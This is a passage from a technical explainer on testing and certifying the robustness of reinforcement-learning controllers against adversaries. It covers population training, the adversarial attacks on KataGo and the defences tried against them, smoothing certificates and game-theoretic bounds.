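This bound assumes an accurate matrix. With 20 policies on each side and 100 contests per pair, the matrix takes 40,000 contests, and each win rate can still have a standard error of 5 percentage points. More seriously, nobody knows $\delta_A$ for a deep network. PSRO may stop because the controller is secure or because the attacker's training failed, and the matrix looks the same in both cases.

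League training, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, adds specialists to the population. Main agents train against themselves and all past policies. Main exploiters train against the main agents to expose their weaknesses, and league exploiters do the same against the whole population.

### A comparison in a fighting game

Ding compares these methods in the video game Street Fighter II, in a study first published with Li, Karten and Jin in 2024. Both players control the same character and see only the screen. The population methods all start from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

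For each method, the test freezes the policy with the highest Elo rating, a score based on results against other players. A fresh attacker then trains against that policy until its results stop improving. The two numbers in each cell are for controllers on the left and right of the screen, and the win rates are averages over three training runs:

| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Elo rating | Fresh attacker's win rate |
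|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides learn at once | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Both learn, at different speeds | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% / 99% |

New attackers won 88% to 100% of their fights against every controller that had trained in two-player games. People could also beat the controllers fairly consistently by defending and kicking low at the right moments.

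Ding concludes that league training and PSRO can make policies more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The improvement is small, and with three runs per result, the differences among the two-player methods are mostly within the variation between runs. On the left side, league training rated 600 Elo points above the method in which both sides learn at once, a gap that normally means winning 97% of the time. That rating reflects play against the other policies in the test, and new attackers beat the two methods' policies almost equally often.

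Ding uses the fresh attacker's win rate as the exploitability, taking the game value to be 0. But if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the value is about 1/2 when the two sides are evenly matched. The measured exploitability is then between 0.38 and 0.50, and 0.50 is the maximum.

The test is also unfair to PSRO because PSRO's guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, but the attacker faced only one policy from the population. Similarly, in the guarding game, either fixed guard position is more exploitable than the equilibrium mixture of the two.

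### Switching among policies in deployment

The defender has to deploy the mixture itself to benefit from it. The simplest way is to draw a policy at random before each episode and keep the draw secret. The individual policies don't need to be good. In the guarding game, always guarding the larger target has a worst-case loss of 1, and so does choosing a target by coin flip. A defender who uses the first policy with probability 1/3 and the coin flip otherwise guards the larger target with probability 2/3, which gives the lowest possible worst-case loss.

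The defender must draw again often enough. Suppose it draws a fixed guard position with the equilibrium probabilities but keeps that position for 100 rounds. An attacker who sees where the guard stands after the first round can hit the other target from then on. The loss is 1 a round if the guard is at the larger target and 2 if it is at the smaller, so the average is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 = \tfrac{4}{3},$$

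or twice the game value. The same problem can arise within a single long episode. Attackers used to train or test a switching defence therefore need a memory, so that they can identify the current policy and respond to it.

The defender can also learn the probabilities during deployment by treating each policy as one action of a no-regret algorithm. If every episode starts fresh, the average loss eventually falls to at most what the best fixed mixture of those policies guarantees. That condition fails if an attack does lasting damage. Switching also can't help if every policy in the library has the same weakness.

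### Three attempts to defend a Go program

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024; AAAI 2025) is the most thorough test of such training. It follows up the cyclic attack on KataGo, in which the attacker captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. Go should be a favourable case for defence, since KataGo is far better than any human, the attacker can make only legal moves, and even amateurs can learn to stop the attack. They do so by capturing the attacker's stones inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring.

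KataGo's developer tried the first defence, positional training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-picked cyclic positions. The original attacker's win rate fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. They don't give the search setting for the 92%, so we can't compare it directly with the win rates below.

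The second defence alternated between training KataGo and training an attacker for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. A new attacker then trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different type.

New attackers beat all three defences. The compute shares below include training that an attacker inherited from earlier attackers, and a dash means that the paper's main results give no figure for that setting:

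| Defended program | New attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of the program's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Large cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | Under 5% |
| After nine rounds | Stalling | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
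| After nine rounds | Last in the series | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | Fine-tuned cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December network to its training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the large cyclic attacker, which beat the May network most of the time. It started from an earlier attacker and took the equivalent of 293 more days on one V100 graphics processor, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the network it beat.

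The gift attack exploits a rule against repeating an earlier board position, rather than using a ring. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back immediately, but the rule forbids this. A group of the attacker's stones that had seemed lost then survives. The attack quickly loses its effectiveness above 1,024 visits.

KataGo's developer replied that the particular variants matter less than they seem to. The number of possible cyclic fights is enormous, and each attacker finds one or two weaknesses somewhat arbitrarily, then searches no further. Cyclic groups are rare when KataGo plays against itself, so it trains on too few of them, and what it learns from other fights doesn't carry over well. He regards the gift attack as a separate blind spot only two or three moves deep. When he changed the repetition rule, the raw network's predictions in these positions stayed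 the same, perhaps because the rule almost never matters in ordinary games.

This explanation fits the nine-round experiment. Each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained with. The attackers then changed the size and position of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to stop, but KataGo had to learn each one separately.

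Training the attackers also took far more compute than training the defenders: 5,114 GPU-days over the nine rounds, compared with 282. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that this defence might work if varied attacks could be generated with less compute. The defence would still need to cover enough of the possible variants.

The results also show how uncertain $\delta_A$ is in practice. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly once KataGo used 16 visits or more, which could have suggested that those versions were secure. But the last attacker beat all nine versions, even with much more search, so randomly switching among them would not have stopped it.

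Where the attacker's training started also mattered. The atari attacker, named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move, started from an early attacker that didn't use rings. Its progress levelled off when it was winning 4% of games at 4,096 visits, whereas the last attacker in the series won 59%. A defender who had trained only the atari attacker would have concluded that 4,096 visits made the program almost safe.

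One suggestion is that KataGo's network judges whether a group of stones is safe by looking at small neighbourhoods, which could fail on large rings. A transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it is superhuman at 65,536 visits. It still lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had never trained against it, and 78% at 65,536 visits to a fine-tuned version of that attacker.

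The transformer made the same basic mistake even on an 11-by-11 board. In one position that Black was winning, it gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered that estimate to 1.7%. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it became stronger at ordinary Go.

Unlike the other defended programs, the transformer took less compute to train than its attacker, because its own training was short. Fine-tuning the attacker alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. The result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on one type of network, but not that the attack takes little compute. The remaining possible cause is self-play, which does little to make a program explore positions that neither copy would create.

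KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues didn't test them, because their attack software would have needed changes, so the win rates in the table don't measure how secure those networks are.

### Restricting the attacker during training

Both sides in Go must follow the rules, but in a physical plant the defender has to decide how strong the training attacker should be. The controller learns nothing if the attacker is so strong that the task is impossible, and an attacker that is too weak leaves the controller unprepared.

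One option is to limit how fast the attacker can change its interference. If $\eta_t$ is the change the attacker makes to a reading or a force at step $t$, temporally coupled perturbations satisfy

$$\|\eta_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \|\eta_t-\eta_{t-1}\| \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\bar\varepsilon = 0.01$, for example, the attacker needs 20 steps to go from one extreme to the other. Such an attacker is a reasonable model of wind or a drifting sensor. A controller that averages its last few readings can cancel rapid back-and-forth changes, but averaging does not remove a slow drift.

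Population training can handle this limit if the attacker's state includes its previous perturbation. Each new attacker then learns a best response within the limit, and the matrix game works as before. The controller benefits from memory because past readings help it infer the current perturbation.

Any resulting guarantee covers only attackers that obey the limit. The drift-and-strike attacker on the power line could obey it while drifting but would break it when it struck. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also object that limits over time don't adjust to how dangerous the current situation is. In their example, a robot has time to recover from heavy interference in open country, but the same interference on a narrow bridge makes crossing impossible.

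Their method limits how much reward the attack can put out of reach. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the best achievable value of an action without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best achievable value under the strongest attack. A reward-preserving attack must leave some policy that achieves at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[Q(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. In training, one part of the attacker picks the direction of the interference. Another picks its size, using a learned estimate of how much reward would remain achievable at each size.

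The value of $\alpha$ determines how cautious the controller becomes. It chooses a safer action roughly when the gain in worst-case reward is more than $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the reward lost in normal conditions. If a detour reduces normal reward by 1 unit, it has to improve the worst case by about 0.43 when $\alpha = 0.3$, but by 4 when $\alpha = 0.8$. If the strongest attack would destroy all reward everywhere, the original best policy remains optimal. The controller may then learn to recover from interference, but choosing safer routes would not improve its worst case.

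In a grid example with $\alpha = 0.3$, the method reached the goal, while standard worst-case planning avoided the route. Schott and colleagues also report that, with intermediate values of $\alpha$, deep controllers withstood a wide range of attack sizes and kept their normal performance. These controllers outperformed those trained with a fixed or randomly chosen attack size.

Wu and colleagues make the attacker ease off when the controller is already in trouble. Their method, RACER, gives the attacker the reward

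$$r_a = -\bigl(r_p + R(s)\bigr),$$

where $r_p$ is the controller's reward and $R(s)$ measures risk, such as how far a walking robot's body has dropped below a safe height. An attacker that keeps the robot on the ground therefore loses reward. In a simulated running task with five training runs per method, this gave higher and steadier rewards than ignoring the risk. Making the attacker stronger in risky states made training much less stable.

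RACER also corrects the controller's tendency to underestimate the value of actions as it learns. Many algorithms keep two estimates of an action's value and use the lower one to avoid overestimating it. If the estimates' errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lower estimate is too low by about $0.56\sigma$ on average. Attacks make the two estimates disagree more, so this bias grows. RACER penalises large disagreements, although two estimates can agree and both be wrong. Wu and colleagues report better performance and robustness than earlier methods on several simulated control tasks.

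Both methods restrict the attacker to help the controller learn, but a real attacker has no reason to leave reward within reach or spare a robot that is about to fall. In the guarding game with a camera, for example, a defender who trains against an attacker whose false reports succeed one time in three learns to overrule the camera a quarter of the time when it indicates the smaller target. If the false reports always succeed, this defender loses 1.5 a round, while ignoring the camera would limit the loss to 2/3. Good results for either method would therefore be evidence of security only if they hold against new attackers that are free of the training restrictions.

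### Signs that the training has failed

The most common sign of failure is that a controller beats every attacker from its own training but loses to a new one. An easy early check is to test the controller against attackers from another project. The last attacker in the nine-round series won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. Borrowed attackers can also miss a weakness, so training a new attacker against the controller is still necessary. The cyclic attacker that had trained against the December network won only 5% of games against the nine-round program.

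Cycling happens when a new controller loses to an old attacker that an earlier version could beat. To detect it, the defender has to save every version of the controller and the attacker and play them all against each other. A single rating can hide cycling, because three policies that beat one another in a circle can all have the same rating. The nine-round Go training largely avoided cycling because each version's training data included games from all the earlier rounds. The controller improved steadily against known attackers but remained vulnerable to new ones.

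Training can also make a controller worse at its ordinary job. Some loss may be unavoidable, as in the guarding game, where the equilibrium policy gives up some performance against a coin-flipping attacker. Tseng and colleagues argue that Go has no such fundamental trade-off, yet after nine rounds of training their program was 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo. With both using 4,096 visits, the original won 66% of its games against this program. The last attacker won only 59% at that setting, so it hadn't found the best response.

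The share of ordinary games in the training data affects this loss. In preliminary experiments, Tseng and colleagues found that KataGo often became much weaker when that share was 80% or less. At 95% or more, it was slower to learn to resist the attack. They chose 90%, which seemed to preserve KataGo's strength in those short experiments but didn't fully preserve it over nine rounds. Defenders should therefore measure ordinary performance after every round, against both the original controller and the previous version, because small losses can add up.

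## Comparing game-theoretic bounds with attack results

A trained attacker gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as the retrained Go program showed when one attacker won far more often than another at the same setting. A certificate gives an upper bound. It is a proof, often with a confidence level, that no attacker within the stated threat can cause more than a certain loss. An equilibrium computation gives the game value, but only for the modelled game. Suppose a trained attacker causes a loss $A$, a certificate limits the loss to $C$, and a solver places the game value between $v_{\text{low}}$ and $v_{\text{high}}$. Then

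$$\max(A, v_{\text{low}}) \le W(\pi) \le C, \qquad \max(0, A - v_{\text{high}}) \le E(\pi) \le C - v_{\text{low}}.$$

These inequalities hold only if all the figures refer to the same plant and the same threat. An attacker with a larger budget than the certificate covers can exceed $C$ without contradicting the certificate.

### A guard with a known weakness

Take again the guard who protects the larger target with probability 0.8. The different kinds of evidence give these figures:

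| Evidence | Figure | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker stuck on the larger target | 0.4 | At least 0.4 |
| Game value | 2/3 | At least 2/3 |
| Exact best response | 0.8 | Exactly 0.8 |
| Crude certificate | 1.6 | At most 1.6 |

The crude certificate uses only the facts that neither target is open more than 80% of the time and that no hit causes a loss greater than 2. The exact best response gives an exploitability of about 0.13. Without it, the defender would know only that the exploitability is between 0 and 0.93. The stuck attacker's result of 0.4 doesn't narrow that range, but because 0.4 is below the game value, the defender can tell that the attack has failed.

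### An exact solution of the wrong game

The game value of 2/3 assumes that the targets are worth 2 and 1. If they are worth $a$ and $b$, the equilibrium policy guards the first with probability $a/(a+b)$, and the game value is $ab/(a+b)$. The table shows what happens when the defender plans for values of 2 and 1 but the true values differ. Each policy's worst-case loss comes first, followed by its exploitability:

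| True values | Game value | Guard the larger with probability 2/3 | Guard the larger with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67, 0 | 0.80, 0.13 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.80 | 1.33, 0.53 | 0.80, 0 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.33, 0.33 | 1.60, 0.60 |

If the larger target is really worth 4, the supposedly exploitable controller is the equilibrium policy, and the policy the defender calculated loses twice as much as expected. A solver would still report the calculated policy's exploitability as 0, and more computation wouldn't change that.

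If the model includes every available action and every loss is within $\eta$ of its true value, the worst-case loss and the game value are each wrong by at most $\eta$, so the exploitability is wrong by at most $2\eta$. Omitting an action can cause a larger error. If the model leaves out a third target, the guard never protects it, and the attacker gains the target's full value every round.

In a changing plant, small model errors add up. If a model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state at each step, the simulated and real histories can differ with probability up to 63% after 100 steps. Training an attacker in the same simulator won't reveal these errors, because the attacker learns them too. Ordinary play may not reveal them either, since in a Berk-Nash equilibrium both sides can keep strategies based on false models. The defender should therefore test some attacks on the real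 system or on a separately built simulator. If the larger target is worth 4, a few hits on it would expose the mistake.

### How certificates for learned policies work

Some certificates cover one decision at a time. Interval bound propagation takes the whole range of readings the attacker could produce and calculates the possible outputs of each network layer. If the same action is best throughout the final range, the attacker can't change the controller's choice. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that the time and memory required grow with the network, which makes the method infeasible for complex networks.

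Certifying each step may also provide little information about the total reward. In Pong, for instance, the controller's actions matter much more when the ball is close to its paddle than when it is moving away. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the attacker can change even one action, a total-reward guarantee built from per-step certificates becomes useless or impractical to calculate. They instead certify a lower bound on the total reward directly, which gives an upper bound on the loss.

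Their controller adds new Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every observation before it chooses an action. This is called policy smoothing. The attacker can change each observation by $\varepsilon_t$, based on everything that has happened so far, within a budget $B$ for the whole episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\varepsilon_t\|^2} \le B.$$

If the controller wins with probability $p$ when nobody attacks, it wins under any such attack with probability at least

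$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The noise hides small changes to the observations, so an attacker with a small budget can't alter the controller's behaviour much.

The proof has to account for an attacker who learns about earlier noise from the controller's actions and adjusts later changes accordingly, so the altered observations no longer follow the original bell curve shifted to one side. Kumar and colleagues show that randomising doesn't help the attacker, and that the worst case over all games is the same as if the attacker used its whole budget on one number in the first observation. The standard formula applies to the single shifted bell curve that results. In one simple game the attacker achieves exactly this bound, so no better formula can hold for every game.

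For games with a range of scores, the method has four steps:

1. Run the smoothed controller for 10,000 episodes without an attack.
2. Estimate the probability of exceeding each reward level, and lower the estimate to allow for sampling error.
3. Apply the formula to each probability.
4. Combine the results into a lower bound on the expected reward.

In the experiments, the attacker alters each observation once, when it first arrives. The experiments do not cover an attacker who can also change the controller's stored observations.

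Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, treat the certificate as an optimisation problem. They ask how low the average reward could fall under any distribution of episodes that is close enough to the unattacked one. If $D$ measures the distance between distributions and $\epsilon$ is the greatest distance the attacker can cause, the answer is at least

$$\nu\left[\eta - \mathbb{E}\left[f^*\left(\eta + \epsilon - \frac{J}{\nu}\right)\right]\right]$$

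for every $\nu > 0$ and every $\eta$. Here $J$ is the total reward without an attack, and $f^*$ is a function determined by the choice of $D$. Because every choice of $\nu$ and $\eta$ gives a valid bound, Mu and colleagues can pick good values using 1,000 episodes and then calculate the certificate from 10,000 new ones, with 99% confidence. They also certify controllers against attackers who change a limited number of actions.

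*CROP* (2021) gives bounds on the average reward and on a chosen percentile of the reward, as well as an absolute lower bound based on smoothing each state separately. Mu and colleagues found its bound on the average reward much weaker than their own.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the method of Mu and colleagues to a measure that penalises variable rewards. In a simulated lunar landing, training the controller to avoid risk generally raised its certified reward, but too much caution lowered it again. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. For Gaussian noise and the budget above, Kumar and colleagues' theorem implies that later changes can't make the worst case worse. With other kinds of noise or budget, the assumption could exclude real attackers.

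### How loose the certificates are

Long episodes quickly weaken a certificate based on a total budget. Suppose the attacker can change every observation by $0.1\sigma$. Over $T$ steps this takes a budget of $0.1\sigma\sqrt{T}$. For a controller that wins 95% of the time without an attack, the certified win rates are:

| Steps | Budget needed | Certified by Kumar and colleagues' formula | Certified by total variation |
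|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.5\sigma$ | 87% | 75% |
| 100 | $\sigma$ | 74% | 57% |
| 400 | $2\sigma$ | 36% | 27% |
| 900 | $3\sigma$ | 9% | 8% |

Kumar and colleagues likewise report that their certificates don't scale with the length of the game. In their main experiments, they used a version of Pong that ends after one point.

The last column uses total variation distance, the most an attack can change the probability of any event. Mu and colleagues use this measure when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. Any attacker within that limit is also within a budget of the same size as Kumar and colleagues define it, so the Kumar formula also applies and gives the better guarantee here.

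Sampling error makes the certificates looser still. With 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, Kumar and colleagues' method for games with a range of scores allows for an error of 1.4 percentage points in each probability. Even if the reward never fell below some level, the certificate must allow a 1.4% chance that it will. With an attack budget of $\sigma$, that allowance rises to 11%. This may explain why Mu and colleagues obtained higher certified rewards, especially in Freeway. If the distribution of rewards were known exactly, Kumar and colleagues' bound would be the best possible based on that distribution alone.

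A version of the guarding game with a camera shows how much a certificate can overstate the danger, even without sampling error. Suppose the camera reads +1 when the attacker heads for the larger target and −1 when it heads for the smaller one. The controller adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the reading and guards the larger target if the result is positive. The attacker attacks the larger target in each of 100 rounds and has a total budget of 0.5 for changing the readings.

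| | Average number of mistakes in 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| No attack on the camera | 2.3 |
| Best attack | 2.9 |
| Certified maximum | 3.9 |

The best attack lowers every reading by 0.05. The certificate allows for about 2.7 times as many extra mistakes as this attack causes, because it must also cover games in which one early reading decides the outcome.

In real tests nobody knows the best attack, so the gap between a bound and an attack result is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues' smoothed controllers held up much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak. The certificates were still useful in the short version of Pong and in Cartpole (where the controller balances a pole on a cart), because the certified reward was higher than an unsmoothed controller's measured reward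 under attack.

The noise can also make a controller perform worse. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) reports that noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 cut the success rate to about 65% when there was no attack. The study therefore recommends deploying the controller without the noise and uses the certificate only to check how smoothly the policy responds to small changes. That use is reasonable, but the deployed controller then has no certificate.

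### Bounding a game's value from both sides

A solver can bound the value of a game without fully solving it. Any fixed attacker policy gives a lower bound, which is the least a defender can lose to it. Any fixed defender policy gives an upper bound, which is the most an attacker can gain against it. In the guarding game, an attacker who hits the larger target 40% of the time gains at least 0.6 wherever the guard stands. A guard who protects the larger target with probability 0.8 loses at most 0.8. The value of the game is therefore between 0.6 and 0.8.

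Each round of the double oracle method produces two such bounds, provided the best responses are exact. If the defender used the stuck attacker to calculate the upper bound, it would get 0.4, which is below the lower bound of 0.6. This impossible result is a sign that training failed to find a best response.

When only the attacker knows some fact about the game, the solver needs bounds for every belief the defender might hold. For example, suppose that in a single round of the guarding game only the attacker knows which of the two targets is worth 2, and let $p$ be the probability that it is the first target. A fixed defender policy has one expected loss if the first target is the valuable one and another if the second is, so its average loss plotted against $p$ is a straight line. The game value at each $p$ is the lowest of these lines, which makes it a concave curve. A straight line between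 two known points on that curve can't rise above it, so the line gives a lower bound.

At $p = 0.75$, the bounds tighten as follows:

1. Flipping a coin loses 1 whichever target is valuable, so the value is at most 1.
2. If the defender knew which target was valuable, the value would be 2/3. Connecting the points at $p=0$ and $p=1$ shows that the value is at least 2/3.
3. Guarding the first target with probability 2/3 loses 2/3 if it is the valuable one and 4/3 if it isn't. The average is 0.83, which is a better upper bound.
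4. The value at even odds is 1. Connecting that point to the one at $p=1$ raises the lower bound to 0.83, so the two bounds meet.

In longer games, the solver simulates play to find beliefs where the two bounds are far apart, then tightens them there. It can stop at any time and still return valid bounds for the modelled game.

### What linear-quadratic control allows

If the plant is linear and the costs are quadratic, a formula can sometimes replace the search. Li, Dán and Liu (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of LQG Control under Adversarial Attack*, study a plant with state $s$, control signal $a$ and random disturbance $z$:

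$$s_{i+1} = \alpha s_i + \beta a_i + z_i, \qquad \hat{s}_i = m s_i + c_i.$$

The controller sees only $\hat{s}_i$, the attacker's report of the state. The scale $m$ is fixed and nonzero, but the attacker chooses how much Gaussian noise $c_i$ to add. To avoid detection, the attacker must ensure that each report contains at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\lambda$ bits of information about the state, where $\lambda > 1$.

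This game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomises its choice of policy. The attacker adds as much noise as the limit allows, and the controller relies less on the reports. For a long engagement in which $\alpha$, $\beta$, the variance of the disturbance and both cost weights are 1, the formulas give an average loss per step of

$$0.618 + \frac{\lambda}{\lambda - 1}.$$

The loss is 1.62 if the controller observes the state exactly, 2.62 if it gets half a bit per step ($\lambda = 2$), and 5.62 if $\lambda = 1.25$. In general, the loss stays finite in a long engagement only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\alpha^2$. If the plant's state doubles at every step, the controller therefore needs more than one bit per step.

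The result depends heavily on the threat model. If the attacker can also choose the scale $m$ from a range, the game has no such equilibrium when it lasts more than one step. The model also requires the attacker to reveal its noise level after each step, which Li, Dán and Liu acknowledge is a strong assumption. The formulas don't apply to a nonlinear plant, but they are useful for testing attack software. An attacker trained against the equilibrium controller should come close to the known loss, and if it doesn't, there is little reason to trust its results on harder plants.

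### Does certified robustness mean security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness doesn't yet imply security. They write mainly about classifiers, for which a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input that would receive a different label. An attacker may already have altered the input, in which case the certificate applies to the wrong label. A classifier that gives every input the same label would be certified at every input and still be useless. Certificates can also help an attacker by showing where it needn't search.

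The certificate and the attacker may also measure changes differently. Suppose a certificate covers every change to an 84-by-84-pixel image in which the squared pixel changes add up to at most 1. If an attacker changes all 7,056 pixels equally, the certificate covers a change of only 1/84 per pixel, so a barely visible change to the whole image can exceed the limit. Rotating the image may also fall outside the certificate.

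Cullen and colleagues respond to the argument that partial protection is still better than none by warning that users may take "guarantee" to mean complete protection and neglect other defences. That risk is a reason for clearer wording rather than for abandoning certificates.

Proponents of certificates for controllers can also reply that the objection about altered inputs mostly doesn't apply to total reward, because the defender calculates the certificate from episodes known to be free of attacks, and a useless controller would get a low certified reward. This reply depends on the test episodes resembling real use. It doesn't answer the objection about how attackers measure changes, and it doesn't cover attackers who act through a different channel.

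### Choosing and combining methods

The best method depends on the size of the problem and on which mistake would do the most harm:

| Method | What it gives | Main assumptions | Scale | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | Lower bound on worst-case loss | Test plant and attacker's access match the threat | Any controller that can run in a simulator | Hours on a few processor cores to thousands of GPU-days | Too low, because the attacker is stuck or undertrained |
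| Smoothing certificate | Upper bound on worst-case loss | Total budget; controller uses the noise when deployed | Large networks and images, but short episodes | About 10,000 episodes | Too high, especially in long episodes |
| Interval bounds | Proof that an action won't change | Access to the weights; limit on each reading | Small networks | Grows with the network | No useful bound on reward if one action can change |
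| Exact game solver | Bounds on the game value | Correct model of the plant and both sides' options | Up to a few million states in published tests | Seconds to hours, rising steeply with length | Right answer to the wrong game |
| Population training | Estimate of the game value | Trained responses are close to the best | Large simulated games | Repeated training of both sides | Stops because training failed |
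| Linear-quadratic formulas | Exact game value and policies | Linear plant, Gaussian noise, restricted attacker | Any number of steps | Negligible | Misses nonlinear behaviour |

A defender can combine them as follows:

1. Write down the threat, and use it for every method.
2. If the plant is small or linear, calculate bounds on the game value. Otherwise, solve a simplified version and treat the result as a guide to design.
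3. Recalculate with other plausible values for the uncertain parts of the model, and check whether the preferred policy changes.
4. Train new attackers against the controller exactly as deployed, including any smoothing noise.
5. Calculate a certificate if one exists for this threat.
6. Compare the figures. An attack result below the game value means that the attacker is too weak. An attack result above the certificate, beyond sampling error, means that the threats differ or that one of the calculations is wrong.
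7. If the gap between the attack result and the certificate is too wide to support a decision, look for stronger attacks and tighter certificates. A stronger attack that closes the gap is bad news about the controller, while a tighter certificate is good news.

Often no useful certificate exists, so the defender has only a lower bound and should limit the possible damage by other means, such as a backup controller or a physical limit on what the plant can do.

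### Wording a security claim

"The controller is robust to attack" doesn't specify the attacker or the permitted loss. A sound claim names the threat, the attack budget, the bound and the model. For the guard who protects the larger target with probability 0.8, it could read:

The attacker hits one target per round. It has unlimited computation and knows the guard's probabilities, but not the current draw. If the targets are worth 2 and 1, the expected loss is at most 0.8 per round. If either value is up to 10% higher, the bound rises to 0.88. These bounds don't apply to attacks on the guard or on other targets.

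A claim based on a certificate also has to specify the noise and the length of the engagement:

The controller adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each camera reading. The attacker hits the larger target, worth 2, in each of 100 rounds. It can change the readings by a total of 0.5, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the unaltered camera always reads +1 for the larger target, the expected total loss is at most 7.8.

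The second bound comes from an exact calculation. If the defender had estimated it from test episodes, they would also need to report the number of episodes and the confidence level.

An attack result calls for different wording, because it can't support the phrase "at most":

We trained five new attackers against the frozen controller, each for 10,000 rounds. The strongest caused an average loss of 0.4 per round over 1,000 new rounds, but a better attacker may cause more.

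In this example the defender should add that the game value is 2/3, so better attackers certainly exist.
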